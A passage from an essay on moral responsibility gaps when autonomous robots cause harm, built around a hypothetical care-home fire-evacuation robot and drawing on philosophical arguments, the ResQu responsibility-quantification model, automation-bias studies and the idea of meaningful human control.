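3. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she could control and foresee it.
4. So when such a robot does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.
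5. Yet somebody should, because a human being who did the same thing would deserve blame.

The comparison with a human being separates a responsibility gap from a flood or a landslide. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, includes it in his definition, which says that a gap exists when something that can decide and act, but cannot bear responsibility, does what a person would have been responsible for doing. He admits that this definition also covers animals. It would mean that a care home has a responsibility gap if its cat trips a resident on the stairs, though hardly anyone would call that a moral crisis. So the comparison doesn't by itself show that somebody *should* be to blame.

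### Punishing a machine

Sparrow takes seriously the idea of punishing a robot. Its owners could dock its wages, if it earned any, restrain it, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. He argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us, and if we would feel we had seriously wronged it should it later prove innocent. Such a machine would be a person in the moral sense, so an army that sent it into battle to spare human soldiers would still be putting a person at risk.

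Blame might change a robot's behaviour even if the robot cannot suffer, but that would not settle whether the robot is responsible. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that robots with advanced learning abilities would respond to praise and blame, which would make it more reasonable to assign them responsibility. But a signal that changes how a robot climbs stairs is training, and a hospital can train a nurse out of a bad habit without settling whether she deserved blame for it.

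Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, leave open whether a future machine might feel something. They imagine a scientist who spends a month replacing a person's cells with microchips that do exactly the same job, and they doubt that we could dismiss that person's pain afterwards as nonsense. But the ability to feel pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible. A dog feels pain, and we don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase. The premise that robots cannot deserve blame seems to hold for any robot that a care home could buy.

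### Control over a risk

The claim that nobody controls an autonomous robot is more doubtful. Himmelreich tests it with a deliberately strict definition of control. A person *a* controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order *a* can give such that:

- if *a* gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if *a* did not give the order, *x* would not occur in any of them.

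Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. By this definition he does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, since in similar situations the same order would lead it to bomb something else or nothing. He does control the wider outcome that an armed drone is in the air and may bomb some target. Himmelreich compares him with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A care-home manager who picks the solo setting is in the commander's position. He decides to expose the residents to a robot that sometimes makes harmful moves, even though he does not decide to move the woman.

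Comparing the manager to the killer is misleading, because the killer knows that someone will die and wants it to happen. Himmelreich recognises this and adds a less extreme case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to fetch an injured climber who will otherwise die, and both the climber and a ranger are killed. The head of the team must answer for the decision, but whether they are to blame depends on the evidence available and on whether somebody in that post should take such a risk. Himmelreich says that by "responsibility" he means having to answer for a decision as well as deserving blame for it. He has shown that the commander must answer for launching the drone, but he has not refuted the conclusion that nobody deserves blame when the risk was reasonable.

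Sparrow would object that a weapon that chooses its targets differs from a shell that drifts off course, but this difference does not seem to affect the commander's position. As Himmelreich points out, the drone may mistake surrendering soldiers for fighters or recognise them and attack anyway, and the commander took both risks when he launched it. Sparrow's comparison with parents does not help his case either. Parents escape blame for their grown-up children largely because the children can bear it themselves, and Sparrow's argument assumes that robots cannot.

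Sparrow's better comparison is with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. He says that their commanders do not control them, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible when they kill civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann use the same example, but they think most people would hold the officer responsible. That verdict seems right, but an officer who arms a child has done something terrible before the child fires a shot, whereas a manager who installs a well-tested robot may have done nothing wrong. The example shows that people can deserve blame for the decision to deploy, but it gives no reason to blame anyone when that decision was a good one.

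Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, thinks that a robot would need something close to free will to create a responsibility gap, and that nobody has built such a robot yet. He argues that nothing would connect the particular deeds of such a robot to its makers, so if it murdered someone, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. On this account the care home's robot creates no gap, since it is autonomous only in the engineering sense. Yet Champagne also relies on Matthias's lifts, which have no free will, and his claim about makers is wrong for them. A company chooses what its machine learns from and what counts as success, and companies that choose differently will get machines that behave differently. So an engineer's choices may help to cause a decision that she was unable to predict.

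Johnson objects to the idea that a technology escapes human control by itself. Engineers can design a robot that nobody understands, one that stays well within human control, or something in between, and funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all affect which one gets built. She also separates the decision to release a robot that people cannot control from the decision to accept that nobody is responsible for it. Matthias and Sparrow treat these as one decision, but she argues that the first does not commit people to the second.

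Matthias would reply that we cannot do without these machines. For example, a program could look for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas without an experienced pathologist, and requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat the purpose. Sparrow similarly argues that in war, weapons that wait for human approval will lose to weapons that don't. These are reasons people might choose to build such machines, so they support Johnson's claim that a gap would result from human choices. But while a society can decide who must explain what a robot did and who must pay for it, it cannot make a careful engineer guilty by deciding that she is.

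### The driver with epilepsy

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the premise that blame requires control. They describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He could not steer at that moment, but few people would say that he bears no responsibility, because he knew the risk, weighed it and got into the car. They take the same view of someone who rides in a self-driving car or launches an autonomous weapon. The user cannot predict the particular accident, but everybody knows that cars hit cyclists and weapons kill civilians, and a user who has not thought of this should have.

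Someone who defends the idea of a responsibility gap can answer that the driver did have control earlier in the day, when he picked up his keys. Philosophers call this "tracing" responsibility for a harm back to something the person did control. Either way, the example shows that losing control at the last moment is not an excuse by itself.

The example does not show that everyone who knowingly takes a risk deserves blame when things go wrong, because blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable. The driver looks bad because we assume that his seizures made it reckless for him to drive. If he had gone fifteen years without one, and his doctors had told him he was as safe as any other driver, the crash would be a misfortune. All drivers know that cars kill cyclists, and we do not blame the careful ones merely for having driven. Similarly, deploying a robot will sometimes be the most reasonable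 choice available.

Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap can still arise when nobody could have foreseen the harm. In an example from Matthias, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The parents could have foreseen that a moving toy might bump into a child, but probably not that it would teach itself to gallop. Whether they knew enough to be blamed depends on how specific their foresight had to be, which is unsettled. If a vague expectation is enough, gaps become rare. Himmelreich comes close to this view when he says that anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen. But someone who knows only that something may go wrong doesn't know what to guard against, and that seems too little knowledge to justify blame.

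Other philosophers think that the argument assumes a mistaken idea of responsibility. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no gap, and so disagrees both with those who want to halt the technology and with those who hope to bridge the gap. In his view, holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute with an older one about reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. The older dispute is over whether people are responsible because these attitudes towards them are appropriate, or the attitudes are appropriate because the people are responsible. On the first view, a community might close a gap by changing its habits of resentment. That seems too easy, since a care home could adapt to its robot by always resenting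 the night nurse without making her any guiltier.

### Too many people to question

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that artificial intelligence produces too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to account for a harm. Duff found this duty even in pure accidents. For Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

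Kiener's model is a case borrowed from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver takes every precaution but runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The parents may still ask the driver what happened and whether he was careful, and it would be callous of him to reply that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener supports this with an idea of John Gardner's. If you fail to take your children to the beach as you should have, your reason for taking them remains, and it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. In the same way, Kiener argues, a duty to guard against accidents leaves a duty to answer for one that happens anyway.

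With robots, many people have such duties. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a vehicle up whenever the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the vehicle's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would cause a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, and so do any testers, safety consultants, interface designers and regulators whose work contributed to it.

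In another version, Carol's software and Dan's settings would each have been enough to cause the crash. This is like the case of the two factories with 20 kilograms of pollutant each, where nobody is counterfactually responsible. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan fully answerable, because a second cause excuses neither of them. He excuses an engineer only if her faulty system was a backup that was never used.

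When so many people are answerable, nobody has time to question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility. Someone who does so gives others permission to question her, so singling her out is no longer unfair. The care-home manager could do this in writing before the robot is first used.

Kiener knows that none of this gives us anyone to blame. He reserves blame for cases in which the answers reveal a fault. In other cases, he challenges his opponents to say why we would still need blame once people had answered properly. That is a fair challenge, but the answers may explain very little. In a clear case, Kiener would accept something like "I did my best, but I failed". A lorry driver who said this would have little to add. But forty engineers could each say it truthfully, and the daughter would still not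 know why the robot moved her mother.

### What exactly is missing

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "gap", which can mean several different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of gap.

| Gap | What is missing | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability gap | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The robot drops the woman on the stairs, although everyone who built, tested and installed it took proper care |
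| Moral accountability gap | People's ability to understand what they did with the system's help, and to explain it to others | The nurse followed a recommendation and cannot tell the daughter what spoke for it |
| Public accountability gap | Officials' ability to explain and justify their decisions to the public | The local council runs the home, and no councillor can say how the robot ranks residents |
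| Active responsibility gap | The awareness, ability or motivation that people need to carry out their duties to prevent harm | The engineers never learned that residents may refuse to be moved, so they built no way of recording a refusal |

Matthias's argument concerns the culpability gap. The other three gaps can occur even when somebody is plainly to blame. They also have more obvious remedies, since a supplier can write better documentation and a manager can tell the engineers about refusals.

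John Danaher (2016) described a further gap, the retribution gap. As Himmelreich explains it, people feel an urge to punish somebody for a harm, but there is no culpable wrongdoer to punish. This gap depends on what people want as well as on what anyone deserves. If the daughter didn't want anyone punished, there could still be a culpability gap but no retribution gap. If she does, punishment may fall on whoever is nearest, which is the injustice Sparrow fears for the commanding officer.

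### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups: those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist without much concern, and those who accept that they exist and worry. Peter Königs is in the second group. According to Champagne, who opposes him, Königs thinks the most compelling worry is the practical one that if nobody is responsible, nobody is under pressure to prevent harm. Königs replies that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is as blameworthy as ever. A gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, so blame would have little to correct.

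Champagne finds this position contradictory. "Responsibility" refers to something good and "gap" to its absence, so in his view a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Matthias could equally have called it the responsibility *problem*. Königs anticipated this objection and says that if a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, then he denies that such gaps exist. Champagne would count that as progress, but the practical disagreement remains, because no definition can show whether the daughter has lost anything she needed.

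Huzeyfe Demirtas goes further than Königs and regards such gaps as old, inevitable and harmless. In a passage that Champagne quotes, he compares a soldier who deploys an artificial intelligence with one who shoots an arrow into a war zone. If she took all reasonable precautions, she is not responsible for a resulting death, and Demirtas sees nothing troubling in that. Champagne objects that an arrow can go wrong only by malfunctioning, whereas an autonomous machine can do something dreadful while working as designed. He instead compares the machine to the revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who fly wherever they like. Nobody would issue that gun to the police, but surely that is because its bullets go astray so often. If only one in ten million did, and ordinary bullets went astray more often, the police might be right to use it.

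Lauwaert and Oimann ask what we want responsibility for. One purpose is to prevent further harm, and they note that a programmer may achieve this by repairing the system, even if nobody is an appropriate target for punishment. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can also do. Neither fully replaces responsibility. The repair comes after somebody has died, and people need a reason to test the robot properly before then. A funeral honours the victim but leaves her relatives without answers, and Sparrow holds that they are entitled to learn who was responsible for the death and what the reasons were.

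Sparrow's case rests on respect for the enemy as well as on the relatives. He thinks this respect requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill, because otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly answer for a death, but he objects to weapons for which this is the typical result. Danaher, however, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

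### The form that survives

The remaining argument about blame applies only when the makers and users of a robot took reasonable care and the harm was one of the small risks they had good reason to accept. In an invented example, nurses who decide alone make 20 harmful moves in 1,000 fires, 8 of them through carelessness, while a robot makes 10, even though everyone involved did their work properly. With the robot, ten families have nobody to blame. It would be strange to bring back the nurses and accept ten more harmful moves so that eight families had somebody to blame. A ban on the robot needs some further reason, such as Sparrow's claim about what we owe to people whom we deliberately kill.

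Compensation is easier to secure, because liability does not require blame. Matthias says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, but he also mentions insurance and taxation as ways for a society to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The law also has old doctrines for people who direct others to do harm. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher complains that these doctrines are often missing from the debate about killer robots.

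The argument is strongest when it is about explanation. Matthias says that holding someone responsible can mean expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or resenting, praising or censuring them. Kiener and Himmelreich show that many people owe the daughter an explanation of some kind. The manager can tell her why he chose the robot, and the supplier how it performed in tests. But perhaps nobody can tell her why the robot moved this woman that night instead of waiting for the fire brigade.

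This hardly matters for the lifts in the office tower, because people care about a lift's average performance. It matters a good deal when no agreed rule settles the decision. The daughter wants to know how somebody weighed her mother's heart, her wishes and the other residents against the smoke, and she can't learn that from a good safety record. This gap also depends on the robot's design. If people could read the robot's rules, the manager might be able to explain the decision. A nurse who made the decision herself could give her own reasons, if she had any beyond the robot's recommendation.

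Accepting Matthias's argument too readily carries its own risk. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical danger of military artificial intelligence is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. A care-home manager could do the same. He could tell the daughter, perhaps truthfully, that nobody knew what the robot would do that night, even though he had never asked the supplier how often it dropped people on the stairs.

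## How much of the decision a human supervisor still makes

A manager who wants somebody to answer for each evacuation could choose the advice arrangement, which lets the nurse make the final decision. But if the nurse confirms every recommendation, the residents fare exactly as they would with a robot that acted alone. Her influence, meaning the difference she actually makes, can be much smaller than the authority the arrangement gives her.

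Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, trace this discrepancy to several causes. Some operators lack the powers to carry out their duties, and others cannot use their powers well because the machine is opaque or its controls are poor. Even an operator with all the necessary powers may have little effect on the outcome, because of how the machine performs and how events turn out. The ResQu model quantifies the operator's influence.

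### The human share as a ratio

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Let *X* be the nurse's order, "move" or "wait". Its entropy, in bits, is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how often she gives each order. If she orders a move in half of all fires, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options can have. If she orders a move in 99 fires out of 100, it is about 0.08 bits, because an outsider could nearly always guess what she will do.

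Now let *Y* be the robot's recommendation. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about her order that remains once the outsider knows the recommendation. To find it, one works out the entropy of her orders separately for the fires in which the robot recommends moving and those in which it recommends waiting, and then averages the two, weighting each by how often it occurs. The human share is the ratio

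Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

The ratio is 0 if the recommendation determines the nurse's order, and 1 if her order is statistically independent of it. In the general version, *X* is the action the whole system carries out and *Y* is everything the machine senses, infers and selects. When the machine only gives advice, that action is whatever the nurse orders.

Suppose the robot recommends moving and waiting equally often, and the nurse overrides it at random 10 per cent of the time. She orders a move in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of fires, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. After either recommendation she follows it with probability 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.1, which gives

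*H*(*X*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Her share is therefore about 0.47. If she overrides 1 per cent of recommendations, it is about 0.08, and if she never overrides any, it is 0.

A nurse who overrides recommendations at random still gets credit for nearly half the decision, because the formula uses only the frequencies of orders and recommendations, not her reasons for giving an order. Douer and Meyer assume that the system itself adds no noise, so they credit the human with all the variation that the machine's output leaves unexplained. If she decides by rolling a die, she still has influence because the resident's fate depends on her roll, even though she has exercised no judgement.

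In a hypothetical set of 100 fires, each with a right answer, a robot gets 10 wrong. Its recommendations, its mistakes and the nurse's overrides are each split evenly between moving and waiting.

| What the nurse does | Human share | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides the 10 wrong ones | 0.47 | 100 |
| Overrides 10 per cent at random | 0.47 | 82 on average |
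| Overrides 10 right ones and follows all the wrong ones | 0.47 | 80 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 10 |

The nurse in the last row ruins 90 evacuations and scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her order. A nurse who never looks at the screen, but agrees with the robot nine times out of ten because both have noticed the same smoke, also scores 0.47. The ratio measures how unpredictable a person's orders are, given the machine's advice. A ratio close to zero over many fires is a useful warning sign, but it cannot show whether a supervisor makes good decisions. The ratio also cannot be used to apportion blame for one night, because Douer and Meyer designed it as an average over future events, for people comparing designs. It depends on the assumption that the nurse and the robot behave consistently, which may not be true while she is still learning to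 use the robot.

### Why a good supervisor may contribute little

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They described each party's ability by its sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average appearance of a target and that of a non-target. They calculated how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute to the decision. If she and the machine's designers have the same priorities, her share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is very close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. She follows the machine because it is usually right, not because she is lazy or intimidated.

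Her share of the decision rises if she disagrees with the designers about which mistakes are worse. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, it goes from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. This seems the most important finding for decisions that call for judgement. A robot may estimate the risk from smoke far better than the nurse can, but if its makers gave no weight to a resident's refusal, the nurse has good reason to override it often.

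Douer and Meyer also found that the operator's share is the same whether she must approve an attack or can only stop one that has begun, provided she can also order an attack the machine didn't propose. By that analysis, a veto can give the nurse as much influence as the power to approve, if she can also start a lift herself. But the calculation leaves out time, so it overstates the influence of a nurse who has four seconds to find the handset.

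### What students did and what they felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with the real behaviour of 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, with a red or green square showing how a machine had classified it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap so that half the students were weak inspectors, with a sensitivity of 1, and half were strong ones, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student judged 100 items with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one, whose sensitivities were also 1 and 2.3. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one.

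In a second experiment, 30 students all had weak sensitivity and worked with two strong machines. One matched the students' priorities. The designers had set the other to avoid missing defects even if that meant a great many false alarms, so it showed red for about 80 per cent of items, and only half of those were defective.

For each pairing, Douer and Meyer calculated the share an ideal inspector would have had and the share the students actually had. They also asked the students to rate their contribution from 1 to 7.

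| Student and machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

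The model ranked the pairings in roughly the right order, but it greatly underestimated how much weak students would contribute when paired with a strong machine that shared their priorities. According to the model, they should have contributed 12 per cent of the decision. They contributed almost four times as much because they overrated their own eyesight. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. A rule requiring supervisors to have a large share of each decision would have rewarded these students even though their involvement made the decisions less accurate.

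The students' sense of their contribution correlated at 0.94 with their actual contribution across the six group averages, but it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. The questions also concerned how far they had relied on the machine, which is different from feeling answerable for an error. When Douer and Meyer asked whether "a human remains responsible" with the machine's help, the average answer was 5.9 with the weak machine and between 4.0 and 5.0 with a strong one that shared the students' priorities. So the students thought that some responsibility remains even when a person has little influence. The experiment was about rectangles, so it is hard to infer from it whether a nurse would feel the same about a death.

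### Accepting a machine's mistakes

The weak students trusted a good machine too little. Automation bias is the opposite error, a tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its mistakes. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two forms: overlooking problems the system doesn't flag, and acting on wrong advice. A nurse might not investigate a smell of smoke because no alarm has sounded, or might order a dangerous move because the robot recommended it.

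*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new artificial intelligence product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

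Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model. Graders who did not know the physicians' groups gave those with sound recommendations an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed ones 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

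Both groups had the model's help, so the trial cannot show whether the second group did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the difference may come from the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computational pathology, describes a stricter measure from a review by Goddard and colleagues. It counts how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. A care home could use the same measure in a drill by asking the nurse for her decision before the robot displays its own.

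Researchers disagree about the causes of automation bias. Most of the evidence comes from people doing several tasks at once, but the bias also occurs when people have only one task, so the difficulty of checking the machine's output may matter in itself. Findings on time pressure conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort and when they viewed artificial intelligence more favourably. Some people may also look less carefully when they know that a robot teammate has already checked.

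*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, while all four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. This suggests that some of the bias comes from indifference. Indifference cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists and physicians were also experts doing familiar work, even if no patient's life depended on their answers. The night nurse cares about the residents, but she is doing several things at once and has no quick way to check the robot's estimate of the smoke.

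A supervisor could override a sound recommendation or follow a bad one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, aims for "trust calibration", which means scrutinising advice in proportion to how likely it is to be wrong. This is harder than simply trusting or distrusting a machine, and a supervisor can learn it only if she finds out afterwards which recommendations were bad.

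### Rules that require a human overseer

Many governments try to manage the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. In his view, the evidence suggests that they cannot. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without repairing them, since an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The public gets a false sense of security, the agency and the supplier avoid scrutiny, and the official becomes a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled.

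In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as "quickly becoming the default answer" among American policymakers. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but Douer and Meyer worry that an institution can comply by adding a person who will then base most decisions on what the system recommends.

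A flawed overseer may still be better than none. Even the inexperienced radiologists caught about a fifth of the wrong suggestions, and a nurse who stops one bad lift in five may save a life. But she may also stop good lifts, just as the weak inspectors rejected good advice, and the home may buy a worse robot because it counts on her to catch the mistakes. The home could test whether she makes the residents safer by staging evacuations in which the robot sometimes picks the wrong resident, and counting how many bad lifts the nurses stop and how many good ones they interrupt.

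Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. Agencies could still use human review, but they could no longer presume that adding a reviewer is enough.

### Meaningful human control

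The debate over autonomous weapons produced a similar dissatisfaction. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful" control over the use of force, and that an operator who reflexively pushes a button when a light comes on does not have it, but they had no detailed account of what would qualify. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one, based on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that we are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is our own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help someone, though he knows he should, fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and apply a version of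 each requirement to people and machine together.

Their first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must also be disposed to respond differently if the reasons or the facts were different, so a record of good results is not enough. They give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

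A care-home robot could have the same defect. Suppose nearly all the residents in its training records who refused to be moved lived on the ground floor, and the robot learned to leave ground-floor residents in bed. It would appear to track refusals until it made a recommendation about the woman above the kitchen. Her refusal is a reason not to move her, and the robot is not tracking that reason, no matter how often its past recommendations matched what the staff wanted.

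The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be able to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts that duty but overestimates the weapon. In the care home, the supplier may know that the robot cannot read refusals and expect the nurse to catch them, while the nurse expects to answer for the evacuation but believes that the robot has checked the records.

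For responsibility to trace to the nurse, she therefore has to know what the robot overlooks and have a chance to find out before the fire; having her name on a form is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should with an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. They also think designers have a duty to make this check possible. Responsibility can trace back to a supplier that made the check impossible.

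On this account, the nurse need not take part in every decision. A robot that acts alone could be under meaningful human control if it tracked the right reasons and the manager understood it and accepted that he would have to answer for it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* says that control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and less on how much they cause. The ResQu ratio measures almost the reverse. The nurse who overrides at random has a share of 0.47, even though she makes the evacuations less responsive to reasons.

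Control of this kind doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because it does what he wants and he understands what it does. The example also shows that "reasons" is ambiguous, since it can mean what somebody wants or what really counts in favour of an action. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports the objection that the notion of tracking switches between these two meanings. A robot that tracks what somebody wants can track bad reasons. If tracking instead means responding to what really counts, the danger of smoke is as much a reason for the supplier as for the nurse, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible and tracing would have to do so.

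### When the reasons do not settle the choice

A deeper objection is that there may be no correct answer for a robot to track. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that often the reasons for two options make neither one better, yet the options are not equally good either. Someone may have excellent reasons to become a lawyer and excellent reasons to become a clarinettist, but it would be strange to conclude that the two careers are worth exactly the same and toss a coin. The choice about the woman above the kitchen is similar. Her wish to stay in bed, her weak heart and the smoke all matter, and a robot could detect all three perfectly and still have no correct answer to find.

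Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already proposed handling conflicts between reasons by ranking them according to how closely they influence the machine's behaviour. The machine may then act on the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, safety, the more distant reason, prevails and the car takes back control. Kozlovski replies that such a ranking requires a common scale, which may not exist. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. A punishment calculated from invented scores for justice, deterrence and reconciliation would only look precise.

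The difficulty affects tracing too. Kozlovski describes a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. This reason does not explain why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. Likewise, if the robot reports that it recommended moving the woman because of smoke, the nurse still cannot tell the woman's daughter why the smoke outweighed her mother's refusal.

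Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can partly answer this, because they do not require a system to find the uniquely right action. The system may track the reasons of a designer or policymaker as well as those of the person on the spot. The care home could decide in advance that a recorded refusal outweighs a moderate risk of death, and the robot could apply that rule in every room. Somebody would then be answerable for the choice, but only in conflicts the home had foreseen.

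For the remaining cases, Kozlovski suggests that a system could detect when the reasons do not settle a choice and refer that choice to a person. If such cases are common, as he believes, the robot would be referring decisions throughout the night. In a fire, when delay is dangerous, it would refer them to a nurse who may be at the far end of the corridor helping another resident.

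## What working with a robot partner does to felt responsibility and effort

By the time the robot refers such a decision to the nurse, she may have worked beside it for months, and may think of it as equipment, like a hoist, or as a colleague. Partner framing means presenting or designing a robot as a teammate, through its role, name, speech or human-like form. Tool framing means presenting or designing it as equipment that a person uses and is responsible for. Critics of partner framing worry that the nurse will feel the decision is partly the robot's, and that she will put less effort into it. These are separate effects, since a person can feel fully responsible for a job and still do it carelessly.

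### How a machine becomes a teammate

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items, such as a torch and a mirror, by their value for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments about the items with a computer and ranked them again. The computer derived its ranking from the student's by a fixed rule, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. For example, an item the student had ranked second came fifth on the computer's list.

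Nass and his co-authors told half the students that they and the "blue computer" formed the blue team, and the other half that they were individuals working with a green computer. Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be evaluated only on their own work. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

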